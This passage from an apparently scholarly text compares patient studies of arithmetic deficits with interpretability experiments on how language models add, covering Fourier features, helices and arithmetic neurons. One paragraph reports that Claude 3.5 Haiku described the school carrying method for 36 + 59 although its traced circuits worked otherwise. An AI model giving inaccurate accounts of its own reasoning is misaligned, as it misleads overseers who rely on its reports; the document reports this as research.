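Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise without separate modules, but he denies that neuropsychologists ever relied on a rule that said otherwise. He thinks they infer the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do, and he remarks that nobody publishes papers asking what data prove or complaining that reaction times don't mean much. Simulations such as Plaut's matter because they add explanations for researchers to compare. The psychologist Nick Chater is more skeptical, arguing that no abstract principle makes a double dissociation a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case individually alongside other evidence. The two positions are fairly close in practice, since both require researchers to consider more than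 the patients' crossed scores.

Results from several tasks can help distinguish between the explanations. Jonas and Kording's transistors looked specialized because the researchers compared only three games. If they had run other programs that used the same adding circuit, removing the supposed *Donkey Kong* transistor would have disrupted some of those too. BOO's trouble with prayers and LEC's trouble with dots are similar evidence against modules for single operations.

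A second task can also show that a dissociation depends on how researchers measured it. When ATH answered problems aloud, she got 27 of 36 multiplications wrong but only 3 of 36 subtractions. Cohen and colleagues later asked her to judge whether completed problems were true, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one. This time she made more errors on subtractions (34%) than on multiplications (18%). The researchers attribute the reversal to the time limit, because she usually needed five to ten seconds for a subtraction. She also had to press a key only when a problem was true, so failing to finish a true problem looked the same as judging it false. Their explanation is reasonable, but a researcher who had seen only these scores would have concluded that she was worse at subtraction than at multiplication.

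Chance becomes a less plausible explanation as more patients show the same pattern, especially if a whole group of symptoms recurs. Predictions made before testing also strengthen the evidence. A researcher can usually find some explanation for any pattern of scores afterwards, but a prediction that rules out most patterns could easily have turned out wrong. The prediction that LEC would fail with dots was of this kind, and so was a prediction about addition.

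### One patient and a small control group

Before researchers interpret a dissociation, they need to establish that the patient has one. A z-score treats the healthy group's average and standard deviation as exact. This is reasonable for a very large group, but single-patient studies often include only five or ten healthy people. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray's *Wanted* (2003) therefore criticizes the widespread use of z-scores and recommends methods based on the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a small sample.

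For a single score, the modified t-test is

t = (x − m) / (s √((n + 1) / n)),

where x is the patient's score, n the number of controls, m their average and s their standard deviation. The researcher compares the result with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor (n + 1)/n is there because two things vary by chance. An individual's score varies around the true average with variance s², and the controls' average is itself off by an amount with variance s²/n.

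Suppose healthy people average 97% on a comparison test with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a patient scores 90%. The z-score is −2.33, which gives a one-tailed p of 0.01. With five controls, t is −2.13 and p is about 0.05, which is much weaker evidence of a deficit. With 31 controls, the number who took BRI's and LEC's tests, p is about 0.014, so the choice between z and t matters little.

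A dissociation also requires evidence about the difference between the two tasks. Suppose that ten controls average 95% on both comparison and facts, with a standard deviation of 4 points on each. A patient who scores 86% on comparison has a deficit by the usual threshold (t = −2.15, p ≈ 0.03), while a score of 88% on facts falls just short of one (t = −1.67, p ≈ 0.06). The two scores are only two points apart, so calling this patient's facts spared would be a mistake. The researcher can check by applying the same formula to the difference between the scores. If the controls' differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, the patient's difference is ordinary (t = −0.64, p ≈ 0.27).

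Crawford and colleagues set out criteria for dissociations and found in a simulation that healthy people would rarely meet them by chance. The criteria therefore protect against mistaking ordinary variation for a dissociation, but a statistically sound difference between two tasks can still come from a resource that both tasks share.

### Whether a patient can lose addition alone

In their report on ATH, Cohen and colleagues predicted that no patient would lose addition alone, or keep it after losing both multiplication and subtraction. A simple model shows how far this follows from the two routes. Let v be the probability that the verbal route gives the right answer and q the probability that the quantity route does. If a person uses the verbal route for a proportion w of sums and the quantity route for the rest, then

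multiplication = v

subtraction = q

addition = wv + (1 − w)q.

Accuracy on addition must then lie between the scores for multiplication and subtraction. But a person might try one route and turn to the other if it fails, so two weak routes could give a better score on addition than on either of the other operations. This makes the prediction that addition will not survive alone less secure. Having two ways to add should never make addition worse than both multiplication and subtraction, so a patient who had lost only addition would be a more serious problem than one who had kept only addition.

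ATH's results agree with the prediction, though less neatly than her spoken answers suggest. Answering aloud, she got 8% of subtractions, 33% of additions and 75% of multiplications wrong. Some of her addition errors came from trouble with speaking. For 7 + 5 she said "a dozen... eleven perhaps" while showing 12 on her fingers. Counting such gestures as answers halves her addition errors. In writing, she got only 1 of 36 additions wrong, the same as for subtraction, but 17 of 36 multiplications.

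Other teams have described patients with almost every combination of losses. In *Dyscalculia* (2005), van Harskamp and Cipolotti list six patients with selective deficits, including FS, who had lost only addition, and VP, who had lost only multiplication. They first reported both patients in 2001. In *Independence of basic arithmetic operations* (2013), Salguero-Alcañiz and Alameda-Bailén tested 45 people with brain damage and describe four of them in detail: MNL, PP, ISR and ACH. The table sorts 14 patients by which of three operations they had lost. It leaves out Dehaene and Cohen's own patients because BOO and MAR helped to shape the model.

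| Lost | Spared | Prediction | Reported before 2000 | Reported after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Addition, subtraction | Allowed | | VP, ISR, two unnamed patients |
| Subtraction | Addition, multiplication | Allowed | | DT, SS, MNL |
| Multiplication, addition | Subtraction | Allowed | RG, HAR, BB | PP |
| Subtraction, addition | Multiplication | Allowed | JG | |
| Addition | Multiplication, subtraction | Ruled out | | FS |
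| Multiplication, subtraction | Addition | Ruled out | | ACH |

*Does the left inferior parietal lobule contribute to multiplication facts?* (van Harskamp, Rudge and Cipolotti, 2005) describes one of the unnamed patients, a man who had severe trouble with multiplication and division but recalled addition and subtraction facts normally. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* (Sandrini, Miozzo and colleagues, 2003) describes the other, a woman whose addition and subtraction were only relatively spared. The table leaves out another patient, CB, because he had lost only division, about which the model makes no clear prediction.

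All six possible patterns occur, as we would expect from McCloskey's account, in which each operation has separate processes. Pesenti, Seron and Vanderlinden (1994) had already concluded from BB's case, in *Selective Impairment As Evidence for Mental Organization of Arithmetical Facts*, that people store the facts for each operation separately. The triple-code model allows BB's pattern but does not fully explain it, because if he could still subtract by working with quantities, he should have been able to add the same way. Perhaps he was so used to recalling sums that he did not try.

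Only the ten patients reported after 2000 can test a prediction published that year. If the six patterns were equally common, we would expect a third of the patients to show one of the two patterns the prediction ruled out. Two of the ten did, and chance would give two or fewer about 30% of the time, so these cases are not good evidence that exceptions are rare. The calculation is crude, because lesions need not produce the patterns equally often and researchers may be keener to publish a patient who contradicts a well-known model. The prediction was that such patients would never appear, so a single clear exception matters more than the count.

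ACH is not a clear exception. He was a 40-year-old man with widespread nerve fiber damage, attention problems and mild memory trouble. He solved 94.5% of written additions but only 66.5% of subtractions and 53% of multiplications. When he answered aloud, however, he did slightly worse at addition (66.5%) than at subtraction (73.5%), so his advantage in addition over subtraction was limited to written problems. He compared numbers without error, which makes a loss of the quantity system unlikely.

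The written problems had up to three digits and often required carrying or borrowing, so they tested procedures as well as facts. Sandrini and colleagues' patient understood numbers well but could not borrow. In each column she took the smaller digit from the larger, as children sometimes do when they learn subtraction. If ACH had a similar difficulty, he could have failed at written subtraction even if he could still solve 9 − 2. Long multiplication has even more steps, and a person with poor attention might lose track of them.

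In their abstract, Salguero-Alcañiz and Alameda-Bailén say their patients' results confirm Dehaene and Cohen's two-route model. But in their conclusion they prefer McCloskey's model, partly because they take the two-route model to mean that addition and multiplication share one verbal route and so should survive or fail together. Cohen and colleagues' paper describes a less strict version, in which people can also add by working with quantities. That version predicts patients like ISR, who lost multiplication but kept addition.

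Small differences in score, and whether the patients answered in writing or aloud, also affect how the four are classified. ISR solved 69% of written multiplications, which counted as a deficit, and 70% of spoken ones, which did not. PP's subtraction was normal in writing (96%) but poor when he answered aloud (46.5%), which may reflect his language problems. MNL failed at all three operations when he answered aloud. Retesting the patients with single-digit problems and measuring response times would show more clearly which facts they had lost.

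FS is a more serious problem for the prediction because his deficit was in simple addition, so carrying cannot explain it. A defender of the triple-code model might reply that he confused the signs. Van Harskamp and Cipolotti note that some patients misread an arithmetic sign and then correctly perform the wrong operation. If FS read plus as times, he would get sums wrong even with his memorized facts and sense of quantity intact. He would have to make this mistake in one direction only, since he could still multiply. If most of his wrong sums were the correct products of the same two numbers, he had probably kept his addition facts. If not, the defender would have to accept that a lesion can erase memorized sums and leave memorized products, and would still have to explain why FS did not use his sense of quantity to work the sums out.

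## Filtering periodic number features out of GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed periodic number features from a language model. These features are components of the model's activity that rise and fall at regular intervals as a number increases. Removing them produced a loss like NAU's, in which sums came out close to the correct answer but not exact, and also the opposite loss, in which the last digit of a sum was right but its size was wrong. Earlier researchers had found such features in small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Zhou and colleagues found them in a model trained on ordinary text, and much of the later research on how language models add builds on their paper.

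GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 27,400 addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93". Neither number was larger than 260, so the sum never exceeded 520, the largest number that GPT-2 XL represents as a single token. The fine-tuned model solved 99.74% of 3,420 held-out test problems, missing about nine.

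To see how the answer develops inside the model, the researchers first converted the residual stream after each layer into scores for the possible answers, as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum. Later layers then refined it. If the model were retrieving a memorized answer, a single layer would more likely have produced it.

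### How a few waves can pick out 108

GPT-2 XL gives every number from 0 to 520 a score and answers with the highest. Plotted against the numbers, these scores form a jagged curve. Fourier analysis rewrites such a curve as a sum of smooth waves:

score(n) = c + Σ Aₖ cos(2πk(n − pₖ) / 520), for k = 1 to 260,

where c is a constant, Aₖ is the height of wave k and pₖ is the position of one of its peaks. Wave k repeats every 520/k numbers. Wave 1 therefore has a period of 520, wave 52 a period of 10, wave 104 a period of 5 and wave 260 a period of 2. Researchers can split the contribution of a single attention or MLP module in the same way.

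In the last 15 or so layers, four short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, were much stronger than the rest. All four repeat every ten numbers, so together they carry information about the last digit. The MLPs, but not the attention modules, also produced strong long waves, which give the rough size of the answer.

For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 raised those of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Zhou and colleagues found that the five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to identify 108. The table simplifies this to four waves of equal height that each peak at 108, so a wave of period T adds cos(2π(n − 108)/T) to the score of n.

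| Candidate n | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 110 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 113 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.99 |
| 208 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 3.35 |

The short waves rule out 107, 110 and 113 but give 108, 118 and 208 the same score because they end in the same digit, so removing the long wave would leave those three tied. The long wave favors 108 over 208 but is almost flat near its peak, so removing the short waves would leave 107, 108 and 110 almost tied. Even with all four waves, 118 scores almost as high as 108, which is why a real model needs several long waves.

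Zhou and colleagues checked these separate roles by keeping one wave at a time. With only the wave of period 2, the model still got the answer's parity (whether it is odd or even) right 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, it gave the wrong number on more than 96% of problems, but its answers clustered around the correct ones.

### The filter and the accuracy it leaves

The main experiment removed whole groups of waves. Zhou and colleagues call waves 1 to 49 low-frequency components, because they repeat slowly, and waves 50 (which has a period of 10.4) to 260 high-frequency components.

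The filter works on the output x of an attention or MLP module. Let W be the matrix that converts such an output into scores, F the matrix that splits the scores into waves, and B a matrix that selects the unwanted waves. The filter replaces x with the closest vector y for which

BFWy = 0,

so the new output adds none of the unwanted waves to the scores. The solution is a projection,

y = NNᵀx,

where the columns of N are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the outputs without those waves. This is the same operation as deleting a direction d from the residual stream, except that it deletes many directions at once. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the attention modules, the MLPs or both, and measured accuracy on addition. The intact model scored 99.74%.

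| Modules filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies (long waves) | Accuracy without high frequencies (short waves) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

GPT-2 XL's performance depended on long waves in the MLPs and short waves in the attention modules. The number of waves removed cannot explain the MLP results, because removing 211 short waves did far less harm than removing 49 long ones. It might explain part of the attention result, where the larger deletion also did more harm. Deleting an equal number of random directions would help settle this, but the published table does not include that control.

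The errors differed in kind as well as number. After filtering low-frequency features out of the MLPs, the model missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Filtering high-frequency features out of the attention modules caused only errors smaller than 6. One sentence in the paper reverses the roles of high and low frequencies, but the paper's table and these errors contradict it.

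The MLPs and attention modules are less specialized than they appear in the first two rows of the table. Removing long waves from attention alone lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but removing them after the MLPs had lost theirs lowered it by another 30 points. Similarly, removing short waves from the MLPs had little effect unless the attention modules had also lost theirs, in which case it lowered accuracy by 51 points. Each type of module can apparently make up for some of what the other has lost, much as an undamaged hemisphere may compensate for a damaged one. Even the two least harmful deletions raised the number of errors from about 9 to about 30 in one case and 65 in the other, although Zhou and colleagues write that these deletions did not affect performance.

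The severe losses are good evidence that the model depends on a few strong waves. If it only raised the score of one memorized answer, 108, the result would be a single spike made up of all 260 waves at nearly equal strength, each with a peak at 108. If a filter then removed the 49 long waves, the other 211 would still add up to their highest value at 108, and the answer would not change.

The losses show that this model relies on the removed waves, but they don't show that addition requires them. Zhou and colleagues trained another GPT-2 XL on addition from scratch, without pretraining it on ordinary text. It developed no strong short waves, yet it solved 94.44% of the test problems and always came within 2 of the correct sum. The filtered model did much worse because it had learned to rely on waves it no longer had.

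The short waves come from pretraining on ordinary text and are already present in the vectors that GPT-2 XL assigns to numbers before the first layer. When the researchers trained the much smaller GPT-2 small on addition from scratch, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. It reached 100% in all five training runs when they gave it the number vectors from the pretrained model.

### Why the crossed pattern is not a double dissociation

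We can see how close the experiment comes to a double dissociation by scoring the same answers in two ways, first on whether the last digit is right and then on whether the answer is within 5 of the correct sum. Every last digit is right if all the errors are multiples of ten, and every answer is close enough if all the errors are smaller than 6. The other two entries follow from the accuracy figures.

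| Ablation | Last digit right | Answer within 5 of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs without long waves | 100% | 36% |
| Attention without short waves | 78% | 100% |

Each ablation scores better than the other on one measure, so the two form a crossed pair. A single shared resource, in which more is always better, could not produce this pattern. But the two columns describe parts of the same answer to an addition problem, so the filters damage the same skill in different ways.

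The pattern also follows partly from how the filter works. The filter prevents a module from adding long waves to the scores, and long waves distinguish 108 from 118 and 208, so errors in size are expected. The experiment was still informative because the researchers could not have known in advance how much harm each filter would do or which modules it would affect most.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model could tell which of two numbers was larger. The long waves may well support comparison, since they carry rough size, but here they appear in the model's scores for the answer it is about to give. A model comparing 7 with 5 does not have to produce a sum, and it might represent the size of each number in some other way. Researchers would have to test comparison after the same ablation before they could tell whether addition and comparison both use these waves.

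The experiment also did not test arithmetic facts. People do not memorize sums such as 15 + 93, and the test problems were new to the model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on multiplication, with products up to 10,000, and it reached 74.58% accuracy. They found short waves there too, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, but did not report filtering them out. If the same short waves support both the last digit of a sum and products such as 7 × 8, removing them should impair multiplication and spare comparison, which would be one half of the double dissociation between BOO and MAR.

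### Two paths for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar division between rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they used a second network that approximates the model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. Many of these units respond to something a person can describe, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then traced how these units influenced one another as the model solved 36 + 59.

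They found two main paths for adding 36 and 59. On the first, units that responded to numbers of about the right size activated a unit for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activated one for a sum near 92. On the second, units for the last digits activated a unit for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activated one for a sum ending in 5. A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 is 95.

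To test the paths, Anthropic's researchers set groups of units to the negative of their normal values, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. Suppressing the units for the 6 at the end of 36 shut down the last-digit path but left most of the rough-size path intact, and the model answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain this error, but the same rule doesn't explain the result of suppressing the 9 at the end of 59 instead. The model then answered 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

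Suppressing the units for rough size had the reverse effect, disrupting the estimate of the sum but leaving the last-digit path alone. When the researchers suppressed the unit that combines 6 with 9, the model's likely answers spread over a range of about five numbers. The two paths therefore show a double dissociation within addition, as the filters on GPT-2 XL do.

The unit that combines 6 with 9 resembles a stored arithmetic fact. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have, and uses it even where there is no plus sign. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model has to add 36 to 59 to predict the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995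 to 1998.

The citation is comparable to BOO's prayers because it shows that the unit is not specific to problems written as sums. The unit also complicates any simple contrast between remembering and calculating, because the model seems to use remembered sums of single digits to calculate larger ones.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but the traced paths do not work this way. The adults in Nieder's review could report whether they had remembered or worked out an answer, but a model's report about its own arithmetic is poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

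These interventions are harder to compare with patient scores than the filter experiment is. Lindsey and colleagues describe a few successful examples in detail and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They do not report accuracy on a large set of sums after each intervention, and their addition experiments did not include comparison.

### Numbers as points on a helix

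In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a more exact account of how models store each number. They tested three models of six to eight billion parameters, without fine-tuning, on adding two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the problems, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

In their account, the vector for a number a combines nine quantities. One is a itself. The other eight are

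cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. As the number a increases, the vector moves steadily in one direction while turning around the four circles at different speeds, so its path is a generalized helix. The straight part gives the size of the number, and the circle of period 100 gives it more roughly. The circles with shorter periods give the last digit.

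A model can add two positions on a circle by adding their angles, which researchers call the Clock algorithm. On the circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. After removing full turns, 15 lies at 180° and 93 at 108°. The angles add to 288°, which is the position of 8, the last digit of 108. On the circle of period 100, 108 is also at the same position as 8, one full turn later. The straight part of the helix can distinguish 8 from 108.

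Kantamneni and Tegmark traced these steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the text. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. The researchers could not find the exact calculation the MLPs use to combine the two helices.

They tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix for the original number, and measured how much the original answer's score rose. For comparison, they patched in the original vector itself and a nine-dimensional summary of it from principal component analysis. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

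| Task | Original vector | Helix | Statistical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix restored 86% of the original vector's effect in addition and 95% in subtraction, but only 66% in multiplication by 1.5. The statistical summary did better than the helix on three of the tasks, probably because the model solves them using information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

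The researchers also ablated the helix's dimensions from the first number's vector, which harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add, but the ablation removes both rough size and the last digit, so their effects can't be separated. A closer counterpart to the filter experiment would delete the straight part and the circle of period 100 in one run and the three shorter circles in another, then test addition and comparison after each.

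GPT-J's mistakes resemble those of the model without its long waves. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the problem required a carry, which suggests that a failure to carry doesn't explain them. They think the errors arise when the model converts the helix into scores, since numbers 10 apart receive similar scores, as 108 and 118 do in the simplified example.

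They also examined why a model would use circles. The size of a number lies almost perfectly along a straight line in GPT-J's vectors (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit). Yet when the researchers added numbers using positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 exactly right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. A slightly imprecise measure of size is enough for an estimate but not for an exact sum. Lemer and colleagues had made the same argument about the human quantity system.

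### Whether periodic features do the same work in every model

A strong wave of period 10 in a model's number vectors is not enough to show that the model uses it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes LSTMs, an older type of language model, whose number vectors contain strong periodic components, but simple classifiers could not use those vectors to tell what remainder a number leaves after division.

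*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) extended the original finding with interventions on Llama 3.1-8B. It used addition problems to locate periodic features, then altered the same features while the model worked on cyclic concepts, where counting wraps around as it does on a clock. The model's answers moved toward the number the researchers had chosen. Llama therefore seems to reuse its addition features for these tasks, although researchers have also found neurons in Llama that contribute to arithmetic in other ways.

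The importance of periodic features varies from model to model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum explained less of the activity in Llama 3.1-8B than in GPT-J. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares Llama with a newer model, Gemma 4-12B-it. It identifies directions that affect the models' numerical answers and ranks them by how closely they match the periodic features. The best-matching directions accounted for most of the effect in Llama but less than half of it in Gemma, so a filter aimed at periodic features might miss much of what Gemma uses.

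*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison test. The researchers trained networks on artificial arithmetic problems and found that modular addition depended on a small set of periodic components. Some of the networks also learned to give the larger of two numbers, but in those networks the researchers tested the periodic components only on addition. The experiment therefore does not show whether the networks could still pick the larger number with those components removed.

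## Removing arithmetic neurons and memorized material from language models

Zhou and colleagues filtered periodic features out of whole attention and MLP modules. A finer method is to find and switch off the individual MLP neurons that a model uses for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), using Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 without fine-tuning.

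### How researchers find arithmetic neurons

The researchers used problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300, and kept only those that the model solved. They located the important components by activation patching, using activity from an unrelated problem such as 21 + 17. If r is the correct answer (158) and r′ the answer to the unrelated problem (38), the effect of the swap is

E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ],

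where P is the probability of an answer in the intact model and P* its probability after the swap. A swap that doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 has an effect of 1. The researchers averaged the effect over many problems and ranked the components by it.

Llama 3 8B relied on only a few attention heads for arithmetic, with six each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads that served all four operations copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position. There, the MLPs from layer 16 onward produced the answer. In each of these MLPs, the 200 neurons with the largest effect on an operation, about 1.5% of the MLP's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

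Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple rule, which they call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a certain remainder, when it contains a certain digit, or when the two numbers in the problem are equal.

A language model needs several neurons to identify 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Suppose that one neuron makes numbers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for even numbers, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three rules, and further rules can separate them. People, by contrast, are thought to recall 7 × 8 = 56 as one memorized phrase. Each of the model's rules applies to many problems, so removing one should weaken many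 answers a little rather than erase a single fact.

### Accuracy after removing the heuristics

In the first of two tests, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one heuristic at a time to zero, then gave the model 100 problems to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy on the problems to which it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy on the other problems fell less.

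In the second experiment, the researchers chose heuristic neurons separately for each problem, selecting those whose rules fitted its numbers and correct answer. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

The near-zero score is hard to compare with a patient's. A patient takes every test with the same lesion, but these researchers made a new lesion for each problem and used the answer to decide where to put it. The intact Pythia-6.9B also solved only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions, and the experiment covered only those problems. Removing one heuristic for all problems is closer to a brain lesion, and it left about two thirds of the answers correct.

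The ablation experiments measured only arithmetic, so they do not show which other abilities the model kept. The heuristics suggest a way to test how it handles magnitude. Neurons that respond to a range of values carry information about rough size. For example, one neuron in the first MLP of Llama 3 8B responds to numbers above 100. If the model uses such neurons to compare numbers, removing them should impair comparison, while removing the neurons for remainders should not.

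### The same neurons for digits, words and code

A patient may fail a problem in one form and solve it in another. The patients GOD and SMA miscalculated when they read problems but made no errors when they heard them. Language models also do better with some forms than others. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as digits, as Python code and as short stories. The table gives the percentage of 2,520 multiplications that each model solved.

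| Model | Digits | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

The smallest model solved more than three times as many multiplications in code as in digits. Someone who tested it only with digits would have concluded that it could solve few of them.

The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each form, using a method similar to that of Nikankin and colleagues, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The researchers then replaced the shared neurons' activity with its average over many problems. Performance dropped rapidly as they did this to more of the shared neurons, but doing it to the same number of random neurons had little effect.

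The researchers measure performance by dividing the score of the correct answer by the highest score of any answer, then rescaling the ratio so that the intact model gets 1. A high ratio does not guarantee a correct answer. If the correct number scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the model gives the wrong answer, but the ratio before rescaling is 0.95. The ratio is therefore a poor substitute for the error rates that neuropsychologists report.

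Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair errors. When a model had solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

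They conclude that the failures come from how shared neurons activate on a given problem, not from the model using a different circuit for each form. The repairs are weaker evidence about where an error begins. These neurons lie in the late layers that produce the answer, so copying their activity may only transfer the answer from the successful run. That would correct the error whether the model had misread the story, as in secondary acalculia, or miscalculated, as in primary acalculia.

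The paper cites earlier work for the claim that removing arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected. Its own experiments cover the four arithmetic operations but do not test magnitude judgment.

### Keeping or removing 28 neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies a much smaller set in Llama 3.1-8B: 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. The researchers first searched for the directions in the residual stream that carry the sum. They looked for directions that they could swap between two problems so that the model gave the answer they expected from the swap. They then measured how much of each neuron's output lies along those directions. If d is the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream and R is a matrix of perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions, the measure is

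ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖.

It is 1 for a neuron that writes only along those directions and 0 for one that writes nothing along them. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons exceeded it.

A removal test set the 28 neurons to zero and left everything else unchanged, to show whether the model needs them. A keep-only test set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero and left the 28 unchanged, to show whether they can do the layer's part of the computation on their own.

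Removing neurons and keeping only those neurons can give different results. If either of two neurons can do a job alone, keeping only one does no harm, but that neuron isn't essential, because removing it does no harm either. If the job requires both neurons, removing one causes a failure, but so does keeping only one. The evidence that a set of neurons does the job is strongest when removing the set does great harm and keeping only that set does little harm.

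The 28 neurons come close to this pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent. The researchers also reversed the sign of the neurons' activity, so each one pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
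| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |

The attention heads and the MLPs of every other layer were still working when the model scored 86.4%. They brought the numbers to layer 18 and turned its output into an answer, so the score does not show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. Most of the errors that appeared in the keep-only test involved two large numbers, so the set probably leaves out some neurons that represent large sums. The removal test left about a quarter of additions correct, so the rest of the model can solve some sums without these neurons. The table does not include a test with 28 random neurons removed, which would show how much of the loss is specific to this set.

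The other three tasks are questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14, because August is the eighth month, and later layers turn 14 into February. Removing the neurons damaged addition most. After correction for each task's chance level, addition lost about 75% of its accuracy, weekdays 66%, months 61% and hours 48%.

Llama often added correctly even when it named the wrong month. The researchers copied the relevant activity from such questions into plain addition problems, and the model then gave the right sum in 63% of cases. Similarly, the patient H. Y. could retrieve a product but say the wrong number.

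All four tasks require addition, so the model's failure on all of them suggests that the neurons support addition itself rather than one kind of question. None of the tasks requires the model to decide which of two numbers is larger.

### Digit-position circuits and the size of a lesion

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found far larger groups of neurons. They looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity depends on the digits in one position. For the units, they sorted 1,000 additions by their pair of last digits, so that 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 fell into the same class. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score,

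F = Σ n_c(μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²,

where n_c is the number of problems in class c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity in that class, and μ is its overall mean. The score is high if the activity differs between classes but varies little within them. At the thresholds that worked best, the circuits for units, tens and hundreds together took in 60.3% of the MLP neurons per relevant layer.

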